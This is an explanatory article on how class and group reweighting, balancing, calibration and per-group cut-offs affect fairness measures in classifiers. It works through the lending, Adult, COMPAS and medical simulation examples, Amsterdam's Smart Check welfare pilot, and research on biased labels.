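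Zhao and colleagues built a training method on this idea. They also proved a limit for classifiers whose error rates are only roughly equal:

accuracy gap ≤ base-rate gap × (FPR + FNR) + 2 × error-rate gap

where the error-rate gap is again the larger of the groups' differences in FPR and FNR. In the lending example the error rates are equal, so the limit is 20 × 0.3 = 6 points. The actual accuracy gap is 2 points.

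The method resembles the one that Zhao and Gordon tested on Adult, which penalises a network if a second network can predict people's groups from the first network's internal features. This method uses two networks to predict the group, one for positives and one for negatives. If neither can do better than chance, people with the same label have the same distribution of features in both groups, and any classifier that uses those features has the same error rates for both groups. The method also weights each mistake in predicting the label in inverse proportion to the size of the class. It uses people's groups during training but doesn't require them when making decisions.

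Zhao and colleagues compared the method with four other networks, including one that differed only in having no class weights for the label. On Adult, the accuracy gap between men and women was about 12 points for all four, but it fell almost to zero with class weights and the strongest penalty. Both versions of the method, and an older method, had false positive and false negative rates that were nearly equal for men and women, so the comparison suggests that the class weights closed the accuracy gap. If those rates were exactly equal for the two groups, an accuracy gap of 12 points would mean that the false negative rate was about 61 points above the false positive rate.

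However, the sum of the two groups' error rates rose. Before balancing, decisions about women were more accurate because fewer women are high earners. If the 12-point gap closed while the sum rose, women's error rate must have increased by at least about 6 points. Much of the equality therefore came from making decisions about women less accurate. Some of the extra error was expected, because class weights train the network to reduce balanced error rather than the total number of mistakes.

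On COMPAS, where a positive is a prediction of reoffending and is bad for the defendant, the same method reduced the gaps in accuracy, error rates and selection rates with the smallest increase in error of the methods tested. Without class weights, it reduced the gaps slightly less and increased error slightly more. Since 47% of the defendants reoffended, class weights only move the effective cut-off from 50% to 47%. They therefore sacrifice little accuracy here, but there was also less imbalance to correct.

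### How rare classes affect the fairness measures themselves

A measured gap can also change even if the classifier's behaviour doesn't, because some fairness measures depend on very few people when one class is rare. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, listed all of the about 553 million ways to distribute 56 people in two groups over the four outcomes. For each, they calculated six measures: the differences between the groups in accuracy, selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, and the reliability of positive and negative predictions.

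When positives are rare, a larger share of these possibilities have equal true positive rates. If each group has only one positive, for example, each group's true positive rate must be 0% or 100%, and the groups match in half of the possible outcomes. The same is true of false positive rates when negatives are rare. Differences in accuracy and selection rates are much steadier, because both rates are calculated from everyone in each group. The count treats all the possibilities as equally likely, including those that only a terrible classifier would produce. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

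They also trained six kinds of classifier on samples from Adult in which between 1% and 99% of people were high earners. The pattern was similar, with differences in accuracy and selection rates the most stable and differences in the reliability of predictions the least. Each sample had 1,100 people, and a third of them were held back for testing. When only 1% of a sample are high earners, the test data contains about four of them, so a single decision can change a true positive rate greatly.

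Men and women had the same base rate by design in these samples, so the experiment shows how chance affects the measures but is little evidence of what balancing does when base rates differ. When they do differ, balancing shifts selection rates. As with the mistake in ProPublica's COMPAS data, removing random unarmed pedestrians from the test data leaves the false positive and false negative rates the same on average but changes selection rates, accuracy and the reliability of predictions.

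Suppose a classifier leaves alone 80% of unarmed pedestrians and 10% of armed ones, whatever their race. The gap in selection rates is then 0.7 times the base-rate gap. It would be 8.5 percentage points on the original police data and 28 on the balanced data, even though the police would treat each pedestrian the same way in both cases. A developer who balances the training data should therefore test the classifier on data with the original proportions, as Chakraborty and colleagues did.

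### What happens to calibration

Balancing also makes the predicted probabilities misleading, because it shifts them. After undersampling in the lending example, applicants with a score of 50% have a 40% chance of repaying, whether they are in group A or B. A bank that used these scores to set interest rates would therefore underestimate its losses.

For undersampling, a formula can undo the shift:

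*p* = *kq* / (1 − *q* + *kq*)

With *q* at 50% and *k* at two-thirds, this gives 40% again. If the bank uses a cut-off of 50% on the corrected scores, it makes the same decisions as it would have without balancing, apart from any changes due to training on fewer records. A bank that wants an effective cut-off of 40% can set it directly on a calibrated score, which makes the choice visible.

The formula assumes that the model has learned the balanced sample correctly. Many developers instead use Platt scaling, which learns an S-shaped correction from data with the original proportions. Phelps and colleagues proved that the standard version cannot correct a model that fits the undersampled data perfectly, because that version treats the log-odds of the true probability as a linear function of the model's probability. Using the model's log-odds instead fixes this. If the model makes other systematic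 errors, they recommend fitting a more flexible curve to the log-odds.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the damage on five datasets, using random forests and gradient boosting. The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average distance between the predicted probability and the share of people who were actually positive, in percentage points. Isotonic regression, in the last row, uses held-out records to learn a correction to the predicted probabilities that rises in steps.

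| Method | Average over five datasets | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Class weights | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| SMOTE | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Random oversampling | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Undersampling | 18.6 | 12.3 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Undersampling did by far the most harm. The models' ability to rank people changed little, so a developer who checked only the ranking would not notice the harm. Class weights had a small effect, which is surprising because in theory they shift the probabilities as much as undersampling does. A likely reason, at least for the random forests, is that Liu let the trees grow until each final branch contained only one class, and weights cannot change the proportions in such a branch. The constant shift therefore describes logistic regression better than it describes trees grown this way.

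On a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.8 to 39.5 points. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set having only about 50 records, because a balanced random sample of the same size led to almost the same error. But because that sample was also balanced, the comparison cannot separate the effect of having few records from that of balancing the classes.

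Recalibrating the SMOTE models made them better calibrated than the untreated ones. The study did not recalibrate the untreated models, so it doesn't show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone.

Liu also tried to correct SMOTE with a formula equivalent to the one for undersampling, but it failed. With gradient boosting, the average calibration error rose from 9.0 to 9.6 points, and on Adult it rose from 3.5 to 8.2. Isotonic regression reduced the average to 2.6. Undersampling removes random members of a class, so those who remain are still typical of it and only the class proportions change. SMOTE adds invented people who lie between real ones, which can change what a typical positive looks like, and a formula that corrects only the proportions cannot undo that.

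Liu offers this explanation as a hypothesis and has not tested it formally, but the results on Adult are consistent with it. After SMOTE, the probabilities were still close to correct, so a formula that assumed a full shift introduced an error.

The study measured calibration for each dataset as a whole, so it is unclear whether balancing harms one group's scores more than another's. Undersampling could especially harm small groups, since it discards records from groups that have few to begin with. In the police data, undersampling left 160 of the 4,616 unarmed white pedestrians for training and testing.

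## What does weighting by group and class together do, and who bears the cost?

Class balancing gives every repayer the same weight, regardless of group. A developer can also choose a separate weight for each combination of group and label, so that both groups have the same base rate in the weighted data. If the model uses group membership, this has the same effect as giving each group its own cut-off, with a stricter one for the group with the higher base rate. When a positive classification is favourable, that group therefore bears the loss, which is largest per member when the group is small.

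### Making the weighted base rates equal

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described the best-known version, reweighing, in 2012. Each person's weight is the number of people who would share their group and label if group and label were unrelated, divided by the number who actually do. In the lending example, 40% of all applicants would repay, so A would have 400 repayers if repayment were unrelated to group. It has 500, so each gets a weight of 400/500, or 0.8.

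*FairBalance* weights each person by the size of their group divided by the number of group members with the same label. Positives and negatives then have equal total weight within each group, but larger groups still have more total weight.

| | A: would repay | A: would default | B: would repay | B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 300 | 700 |
| Weight under reweighing | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.33 | 0.86 |
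| Weighted total | 400 | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Weight under FairBalance | 2 | 2 | 3.33 | 1.43 |
| Weighted total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The weighted base rate is 40% in both groups under reweighing and 50% in both under FairBalance.

As with class balancing, the weights multiply each applicant's odds of repaying by a constant, but now the constant depends on the group. In A, reweighing multiplies the odds by 0.8/1.2, or two-thirds. An applicant in A with a 60% chance of repaying has odds of 1.5, which become 1, so the model gives them a score of 50%. A bank that keeps its 50% cut-off is therefore using a cut-off of 60% for A. In B the factor is about 1.56, and the equivalent cut-off is 39%. In general,

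reweighing: odds at the cut-off = odds of a positive label in the group / odds of a positive label overall

FairBalance: cut-off = the group's base rate

The table applies these formulas to the lending example and to men and women in the Adult dataset, whose base rates are 31% and 11%.

| Training data | A | B | Men in Adult | Women in Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
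| Reweighing | 60% | 39% | 58% | 28% |
| FairBalance | 50% | 30% | 31% | 11% |

The formulas hold for a model that learns the weighted data correctly and can tell the groups apart, such as a logistic regression of the right form with group membership among its inputs. Dividing reweighing's weights by the size of each class gives FairBalance's weights, so FairBalance amounts to reweighing followed by ordinary class balancing. Both methods set a stricter cut-off for A than for B, and the ratio between the two cut-offs, expressed as odds, is the same under both. FairBalance also shifts both cut-offs so that the model predicts the rarer class more often, which on Adult means lowering them considerably.

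Equalising the weighted base rates doesn't guarantee equal benefit. The bank that equalised approvals at 38% used cut-offs of 60% for A and 40% for B, so reweighing would have given it equal benefit, but largely by coincidence. The bank with fewer borderline applicants had nobody in A between 50% and 80% and nobody in B between 20% and 50%, so reweighing would change none of its decisions and leave the approval gap at 14 points.

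### Would group A prefer to be judged as B?

Separate cut-offs on a shared score usually fail preferred treatment, the condition that no group would get more benefit from another group's classifier than from its own. Reweighing and FairBalance also fail it if people with the same file are equally likely to repay in either group. A member of A who applied as a member of B would then face a cut-off of 39% instead of 60% under reweighing, or 30% instead of 50% under FairBalance. If a positive meant detention, A's higher cut-off would favour A, and members of B would be better off under A's classifier.

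The result can change if group membership itself helps to predict repayment. Applying as a member of B then lowers both the cut-off and the applicant's estimated chance of repaying, and the lower estimate may outweigh the lower cut-off. In the simulations described below, members of one group had log-odds of the outcome 0.7 higher than members of the other with the same recorded features, and reweighing removed only about half of that advantage. Members of the higher group would therefore still have received fewer positive predictions if the model had treated them as members of the other group.

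### What FairBalance guarantees

*FairBalance* aims for equal error rates and proves two propositions about scores. Let *x* be the average score of people in a group whose true label is negative and *y* the average score of those whose true label is positive. At the end of training, the weighted errors of a logistic regression add up to zero. If they also add up to zero within each group, then

*x*/(1 − *y*) = weighted positives / weighted negatives

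Without weights, this is the equation that Kleinberg and colleagues used to show that calibrated scores cannot have equal averages in both groups.

According to the first proposition, the groups can have equal averages only if they have the same ratio of weighted positives to weighted negatives. Reweighing and FairBalance both meet this condition, but meeting it doesn't guarantee equal averages. Under FairBalance, the ratio is 1 in both groups, yet defaulters could average 20% and repayers 80% in group A, while the averages are 30% and 70% in group B.

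The second proposition concerns this case. When the ratio is 1, *x* and *y* add up to 100% in every group. The difference between the groups in one average therefore exactly cancels the difference in the other, and a common measure called the average odds difference is zero. In the example, the model is worse at telling repayers from defaulters in B, but the average odds difference does not detect this because the two differences cancel.

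Reweighing doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the weighted scores are no longer calibrated. A score of 50% now means a 60% chance of repaying in group A and a 39% chance in group B.

The proofs assume that the labels are correct and that errors add up to zero within each group. A logistic regression that includes one two-valued group attribute meets the second assumption automatically. With two, such as sex and race, it may not, because the model has no separate adjustment for each of the four combinations. The guarantee also covers only average scores on the training data, so the gap in actual decisions can be larger.

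### How the two methods performed

The paper tests both methods with logistic regression on eight datasets, using 30 random train-test splits. Each cell in the table gives the results without weights, with reweighing and with FairBalance. The gap is half the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group sums of true positive and false positive rates. The score gap is the same measure calculated from average scores.

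| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Decision gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85, 84, 81 | 14, 8, 3 | 14, 4, 2 |
| COMPAS | 67, 67, 66 | 31, 7, 5 | 15, 3, 2 |
| Bank marketing | 90, 90, 84 | 9, 4, 2 | 8, 3, 1 |
| German credit | 76, 75, 72 | 29, 16, 15 | 18, 7, 9 |
| Credit card default | 81, 81, 69 | 6, 5, 13 | 8, 1, 1 |

On three other datasets, each with fewer than 1,000 records, the decision gap hardly changed.

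On COMPAS, reweighing removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. FairBalance reduced the gap further on Adult and bank marketing but lowered accuracy more. The paper concludes that FairBalance does little damage to performance, but that mainly describes how well the model ranks people, which barely changed. The accuracy losses are what one would expect from moving the cut-off to each group's base rate when one class is rare.

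On the credit card data, FairBalance reduced the gap in scores from 8 points to 1 but more than doubled the gap in decisions. Two groups can have the same average score but different shares of people above the cut-off. FairBalance moved the cut-off to a part of the scale where these shares apparently differed more. A developer who makes yes-or-no decisions should therefore measure the gap in decisions directly.

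The paper also tests Fair-SMOTE, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues that adds synthetic records until every combination of group and label is equally common. Its decision gaps were broadly similar to FairBalance's, but it took 143 seconds on the Adult dataset, compared with 1.2 seconds for FairBalance. Two methods that delete suspect training records without balancing the groups did little to reduce the gaps.

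### Who loses when reweighing narrows a gap

The tests above show only the size of each gap. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used simulated medical data to measure the effects on each group separately. A positive here is a prediction that a patient has a health problem. This prediction benefits patients who do have one, because a false negative is a missed case.

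The simulation generated each patient's outcome from a logistic model with three features and group membership. Group B always had a base rate of about 10%. Group A had a base rate of 7%, 10% or 13.5% and made up either 20% or 50% of the population, which gives six conditions. Each condition had 3,000 runs, and each run drew 10,000 patients, trained models on 7,000 and tested them on the other 3,000. Six kinds of classifier were trained with and without reweighing: logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, logistic regression with that penalty, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. The cut-off was always 50%.

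With logistic regression, reweighing roughly halved the gap in selection rates whenever the base rates differed. For example, when A had the higher base rate, the gap fell from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. Reweighing made almost no difference when the base rates were equal.

When A was a minority with the higher base rate, reweighing also reduced the gap in false negative rates from 10.3 to 2.1 points. But A's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of A, while B's rate fell by only about 2 points. So 74% of the reduction in the gap came from making A worse off. That share was 42% when the groups were of equal size and 15% when the group with the higher base rate was the majority.

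The next table compares the effects on whichever group had the higher base rate. The equivalent cut-offs follow from the base rates.

| Group with the higher base rate | Share of population | Equivalent cut-off | Rise in false negative rate (points) | More missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (13.5%, against 10% in B) | 20% | 57% | 6.1 | 82 |
| A (13.5%, against 10% in B) | 50% | 54% | 3.6 | 48 |
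| B (10%, against 7% in A) | 50% | 54% | 5.3 | 53 |
| B (10%, against 7% in A) | 80% | 52% | 2.0 | 20 |

In the two conditions with equal-sized groups, the cut-off rose by about the same amount, but B's false negative rate rose more than A's. Ionescu and colleagues explain that more of B's positive cases were close to the cut-off, so a similar shift made the model miss more of them.

Reweighing changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points across all six classifiers. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap between groups would conclude that the gain in fairness had no downside.

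### Why small groups are shifted most

Reweighing moves each group's weighted base rate to the rate for the whole population. A large group has more influence on that overall rate, so its own rate is already close to it, while a small group's rate has to move further. In the lending example, A and B are the same size and reweighing sets A's cut-off at 60%. If A made up a tenth of the applicants, the overall base rate would be 32%, and reweighing would raise A's cut-off to 68% but lower B's only to 48%. FairBalance's cut-offs do not depend on group size, because they equal each group's own base rate.

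In a population of 10,000 patients where A is the minority with the higher base rate, reweighing adds about 16 missed cases among A's 2,000 members and prevents about 17 among B's 8,000. The total barely changes, but the additional missed cases fall on a group a quarter the size of B.

By the same arithmetic, reweighing can also favour a small group. When A was a minority with the *lower* base rate, its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points while the majority's rose by 2.0. In a population of 10,000, reweighing again prevents about 16 missed cases, this time in A, and adds about 16 in the majority. Someone who cares most about the smaller group could reasonably welcome reweighing in this condition and reject it in the other, although it shifts about the same number of errors between groups in both.

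### The decision tree and the limits of the simulation

The false negative rate of the group with the higher base rate rose under every classifier. When that group was a minority, the rate rose by between 3.9 points with gradient boosting and 6.2 points with the penalised logistic regression. When it was the majority, the rate rose by 1.4 to 2.3 points.

Without weights, the decision tree's false negative rates for a minority with the higher base rate and for the majority were only 0.3 points apart. Reweighing raised the minority's rate but left the majority's almost unchanged, which widened the gap to 4.3 points and reversed its direction. Group size mattered less for the tree, since the rate rose by 4.5 points when the group with the higher base rate was a minority and by 4.4 when the two groups were equal in size.

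A likely reason is that reweighing responds to differences in base rates and ignores the errors a particular model makes. If the model's false negative rates are already equal, the weights still shift both groups. A developer who wants equal false negative rates should check that a gap exists before using reweighing to close it.

Ionescu and colleagues used simulated data so that the outcomes were known to be correct. If a group's cases are under-recorded, raising its predicted risk may correct an error rather than introduce one. The three simulated patient features were unrelated to group membership, so the models could distinguish the groups only by the recorded attribute. Many clinical models leave out race, and reweighing would then have to work through features correlated with it, with less predictable effects. The study used a single cut-off of 50% for conditions that affect about one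 patient in ten, whereas clinicians often act on much lower risks. It did not test groups defined by several attributes at once, where weights can be extreme, or compare reweighing with other methods.

### Choosing cut-offs or balancing ratios directly

Weighting acts like a change of cut-offs, so a developer can set the cut-offs openly instead. Ionescu and colleagues suggest this when the aim is equal false negative rates, since the developer can then choose cut-offs that equalise those rates without making selection rates more similar.

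In *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*, Gittlin (2025) chose a cut-off for each group to maximise balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus balanced error. Gittlin tested seven kinds of model on credit card default data, with men and women as the groups, and on the Adult dataset, with racial groups. For logistic regression on the credit card data, balanced accuracy was 60.3% with the standard cut-off, 65.0% after oversampling with SMOTE, which creates synthetic positives, 68.7% with group cut-offs on the original data, and 66.3% with SMOTE and group cut-offs combined. On Adult, the logistic regression figures were 67.4%, 73.8%, 75.3% and 74.7%, in the same order.

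These results support adjusting the cut-off instead of inventing records, but they give little evidence on whether the groups need different cut-offs. On average, approving someone with repayment probability *p* adds *p* divided by the number of repayers to the true positive rate, and (1 − *p*) divided by the number of defaulters to the false positive rate. Approval therefore improves overall balanced accuracy only if *p* is above the overall base rate. If the probabilities are right, a 40% cut-off for both groups maximizes balanced accuracy in the lending example. Gittlin did not test a tuned cut-off shared by both groups, so much of the improvement may have come from lowering the cut-off for everyone.

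Different cut-offs make sense if the aim is to maximise balanced accuracy within each group. By the same argument, the best cut-off for each group is then its own base rate, which is 50% for A and 30% for B, as under FairBalance. Gittlin also chose cut-offs to maximise the balanced accuracy of the worst-served group. On Adult, this did not always beat SMOTE with the standard cut-off. With one version of gradient boosting, for example, the worst-served group's balanced accuracy was 75.3% with tuned cut-offs and 77.4% with SMOTE.

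A bank that uses a different cut-off for each group has to know an applicant's group when it makes the decision. A developer who uses weights needs that information only for the training data, provided the model does not use group membership.

Another option is to search for the best degree of balancing. Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, studied data in which one class and one group are both rare. Their main example was a synthetic dataset of bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent and about 4% came from people aged 50 or over. A positive is a prediction of fraud, which is bad for the customer. They varied three quantities between their original values and full balance: the share of older customers in the training sample, the share of frauds, and the ratio between the two age groups' rates of honest applications. They trained a model for each combination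 and scored it on how well it detected fraud and how close it came to flagging both age groups equally often.

On the small test set used in the final round of the search, the best combinations came close to equality. Across five methods, the model flagged older customers between 0.93 and 1.01 times as often as younger ones. This near-equality mostly disappeared on a test set of about 100,000 records, where the ratio was between 0.51 and 0.78. Yalcin and colleagues still consider the deterioration acceptable.

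Chance probably explains much of the difference. The small test set had 1,000 records, including only about 43 older customers and 11 frauds, and the search picked the best of more than a thousand combinations. With so few people in one group, some combinations would appear equal by luck. The ratios held up better on the vehicle insurance data, where four of the five methods had ratios between 0.88 and 1.00 on the larger test set, though one of those four achieved its ratio by flagging nearly everyone.

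The best degree of balancing also differed between kinds of model, so a developer cannot reuse the ratios from a published study. They would have to repeat the search, with a separate test set large enough to contain many members of the smaller group.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam reweighted the training data for Smart Check, a model that predicted whether a welfare application deserved further investigation. The city then tried the model on real applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses figures the city supplied. A positive prediction was bad for the applicant, because investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes.

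The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality, sex or age. The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of all applicants in each group. The table gives results for the original model. The base rates in the first row can be calculated from the other rows.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
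|---|---|---|
| Truly worth investigating | 60% | 47% |
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. As in the COMPAS dispute, the reliability of the flags showed the opposite disparity, since flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

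The city's measure is also less demanding than equal false positive rates. With these base rates, a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the model wrongly flagged the same share of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still be about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch applicant in the same position.

To correct the model, the city gave less weight to applications from non-Western nationals that had been worth investigating and more weight to those that had not. It did the opposite for Western nationals. Reweighing shifts the weights in this direction when non-Western applicants have the higher recorded base rate. In tests, the shares of people wrongly flagged in the two groups became almost equal. But the gap in the reliability of flags grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between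 full-time parents and other applicants.

Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once. Weighting alone is unlikely to do this, since it adds no information about the applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting for migration background would not ensure fair treatment of subgroups such as women with a migration background.

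The city then used the model to screen new applications in a pilot. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model scored nearly 1,600 of them. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the official description of the model, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

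In the pilot, the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, although the original model had been biased against men. It sent more people for investigation than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. In internal tests before the pilot, it had seemed 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

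The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have raised the cut-off.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The base rates among new applicants may have differed from those in the training data. The weights correct for the gap between groups in past investigations, so if the gap among new applicants is smaller, the same weights correct too much. Past investigations are a poor guide to the gap among new applicants, because caseworkers chose whom to investigate and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. The model also had no direct information about nationality, so the correction had to work through other features, whose relationship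 to nationality may have changed. Some of the differences may be due to chance, given the size of the pilot.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, though some members of the project had wanted another year to improve the model. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city went back to caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

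## Does it matter whether the difference in base rates is real?

A recorded gap in base rates can have three explanations. The groups may really differ, as they do for some inherited diseases. The gap may be partly or wholly an error in the records about one group. Or the gap may be real but result from past injustice, such as exclusion from well-paid jobs. If the records are wrong, equal benefit may leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. If the gap is real, equal benefit does reduce accuracy, and if the gap also results from injustice, people disagree about who should bear that loss.

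### When the records are wrong about one group

Suppose now that groups A and B have the same true base rate. In each group, 400 of the 1,000 applicants would repay. But a quarter of B's repayers appear in the bank's records as defaulters, perhaps because a payment company lost their files. The recorded base rates are therefore 40% for A and 30% for B.

The table compares a classifier that predicts the truth perfectly with one that reproduces the records perfectly. A positive decision is a loan. Each cell gives the figures for A and B.

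| | Predicts the truth, judged by the truth | Predicts the truth, judged by the records | Reproduces the records, judged by the truth | Reproduces the records, judged by the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 40%, 40% | 40%, 40% | 40%, 30% | 40%, 30% |
| Accuracy | 100%, 100% | 100%, 90% | 100%, 90% | 100%, 100% |
| True positive rate | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 75% | 100%, 100% |
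| False positive rate | 0%, 0% | 0%, 14% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 100%, 100% | 100%, 75% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The classifier that predicts the truth gives both groups equal benefit and makes no mistakes. But judged by the records, it looks wrong about 10% of B, the minimum error that equal benefit requires when base rates differ by 10 points. The theorem correctly describes the records, but the apparent trade-off is an artefact of them. The classifier that reproduces the records looks perfect by every measure except equal benefit, yet it refuses a quarter of the people in B who would repay.

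Real classifiers are less certain about individuals, and for them the error works like a stricter cut-off. If the lost files are a random quarter, each member of B appears to have three-quarters of their real chance of repaying. Someone in B with a 60% chance gets a score of 45%, so the bank refuses them because its cut-off is 50%. In effect, members of B need a 67% chance of repaying to be accepted.

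### When a fairness requirement makes decisions more accurate

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea with simulated errors, because when a real dataset has faulty labels, nobody has the true ones. They generated some data from scratch. They also used COMPAS, treating its records of reoffending as the truth and then adding errors that depended on the defendant's group. For most tests they removed records until the true base rates were equal. They then compared ordinary classifiers with three kinds that pursue equal benefit, one of them using reweighing.

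Judged by the faulty labels, the classifiers with more equal selection rates were sometimes less accurate, as most studies find. Judged by the true labels, they were more accurate than the ordinary classifier, and their advantage grew with the number of faulty labels. (Wick and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the reliability of positive predictions with the share of positives found.)

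When Wick and colleagues left the real gap in the COMPAS data, equal benefit at first reduced accuracy even on the true labels. It improved accuracy only once they had added enough errors. A developer who suspects faulty records therefore needs to know roughly how much of the gap the errors explain. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. The objection is fair, because the experiments show what happens if the errors have a certain form but not how often they have it.

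Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved a more exact result. Their best remedy is equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in both groups. They train a classifier on faulty data under that requirement and ask whether it ends up as the most accurate classifier for the true data. It does so under these assumptions:

- The best classifiers for A and B approve the same share of each group and are wrong equally often, so the true base rates are equal.
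- Those mistakes are random, so the best classifier is equally likely to be wrong about anyone.
- The data on A are correct.
- The faults in the data on B strike at random among people with the same true label.
- The developer has unlimited data, and the classifier can use or infer group membership.

One further condition limits how much damage the data can have. Let *r* be B's share of the population, *v* the share of B's positives recorded as negative, and *e* the best classifier's share of wrong decisions. If mislabelling is the only fault, the condition simplifies to

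2 × *r* × *v* × (1 − *e*) < 1 − 2*e*

Suppose B makes up half the applicants and the best classifier misclassifies 10% of applicants. Without a fairness requirement, the bank refuses everyone in B once more than 44% of B's repayers are mislabelled as defaulters, because fewer than half of the people it should approve in B then appear to repay. With the requirement, the bank still finds the best classifier as long as fewer than 89% of B's repayers are mislabelled.

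The requirement works because the mislabelled people are a random sample of B's repayers. Those still recorded as repayers are therefore typical of all repayers in B, and the bank can measure B's true positive rate correctly even though it gets B's base rate wrong. If the bank refused everyone in B, the requirement would force it to refuse everyone in A too, and the reliable data on A show how costly that would be. If the lost files belonged mainly to people with short credit histories, the remaining repayers would no longer be typical and the guarantee would fail.

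Requiring equal error rates does not work here because it would rule out even the perfect classifier, which appears to have a false positive rate of 14% in B, as the table shows.

Blum and Stangl also consider people who are missing from the data. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in each group would repay, but half of B's repayers never enter the records. The data on B then contain 250 repayers and 500 defaulters. The best classifier approves half of A and a third of the recorded members of B, so it fails a test for equal benefit. To match A's approval rate in B, the bank would have to approve 125 of the 500 defaulters. Equal opportunity and equal error rates both still work here.

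They conclude that equal benefit is also inadequate against mislabelling, but their worked counterexample involves only missing people. Mislabelling leaves every applicant in the data, so the best classifier still approves equal shares. By the same calculation as before, equal benefit recovers that classifier under the same condition as equal opportunity. Experiments by Wick and colleagues fit this distinction between mislabelled and missing people. When they removed positives from one group's training data, the two methods that equalised selection rates on that data overcorrected, disadvantaging the other group. The third method equalised the rates on a separate, complete set of unlabelled people and stayed close to equality.

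Weighting the data can also correct for mislabelling. In the example with lost files, Blum and Stangl's formula gives each recorded repayer in B a weight of 1.56, restoring B's weighted base rate to 40%. For a model that estimates probabilities, this would lower B's effective cut-off from 67% to 52%. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing moves both groups towards the overall rate, so it would leave cut-offs of about 55% for A and 59% for B, measured by true chances of repaying. Reweighing raised the number of missed cases in Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, where the labels were correct, but here the same kind of shift corrects for mislabelled repayers.

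Weighting fails when two faults in the data cancel out in the base rate. Suppose 200 of 800 people in B would repay, but the data omit 400 of the 600 defaulters and mislabel half of the repayers. The records then show 100 repayers among 400 people, which matches the true base rate of 25%. Weighting has no gap to correct, yet half of the people who should get loans are recorded as defaulters. Equal recorded base rates therefore don't prove that the records are right.

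Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to any distribution of people and any set of classifiers, provided that the most accurate classifier already satisfies equal opportunity and meets a robustness condition. These conditions still exclude many cases in which the groups really differ.

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves more broadly that, for any pair of groups, one can describe ideal data on which the same classifier is both as fair and as accurate as possible, even if it faces a trade-off on the recorded data. But being able to describe such data is no evidence that they match the actual population. The proof shows that a trade-off on recorded data is not enough to tell whether there is one in the world. That requires finding out how the labels were produced.

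### Which measures are most fragile?

Even a few wrong labels can make a fairness test unreliable. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, looked for three problems in 14 datasets that researchers often use:

- The label is a substitute for what the decision-maker cares about, such as a performance review for the quality of an employee's work.
- The data cover only some of the relevant people, such as borrowers whom a bank approved.
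- The decision-maker's other policies affect the outcome, as when a bank charges some borrowers more interest and thereby makes them more likely to default.

Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

Fawkes and colleagues then trained classifiers to satisfy various fairness measures and calculated how unequal each one could really be if a given share of the data were wrong. Equal benefit was the most robust measure, and equal predictive value was the most fragile. Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates were in between, and requiring both was less robust than requiring either alone.

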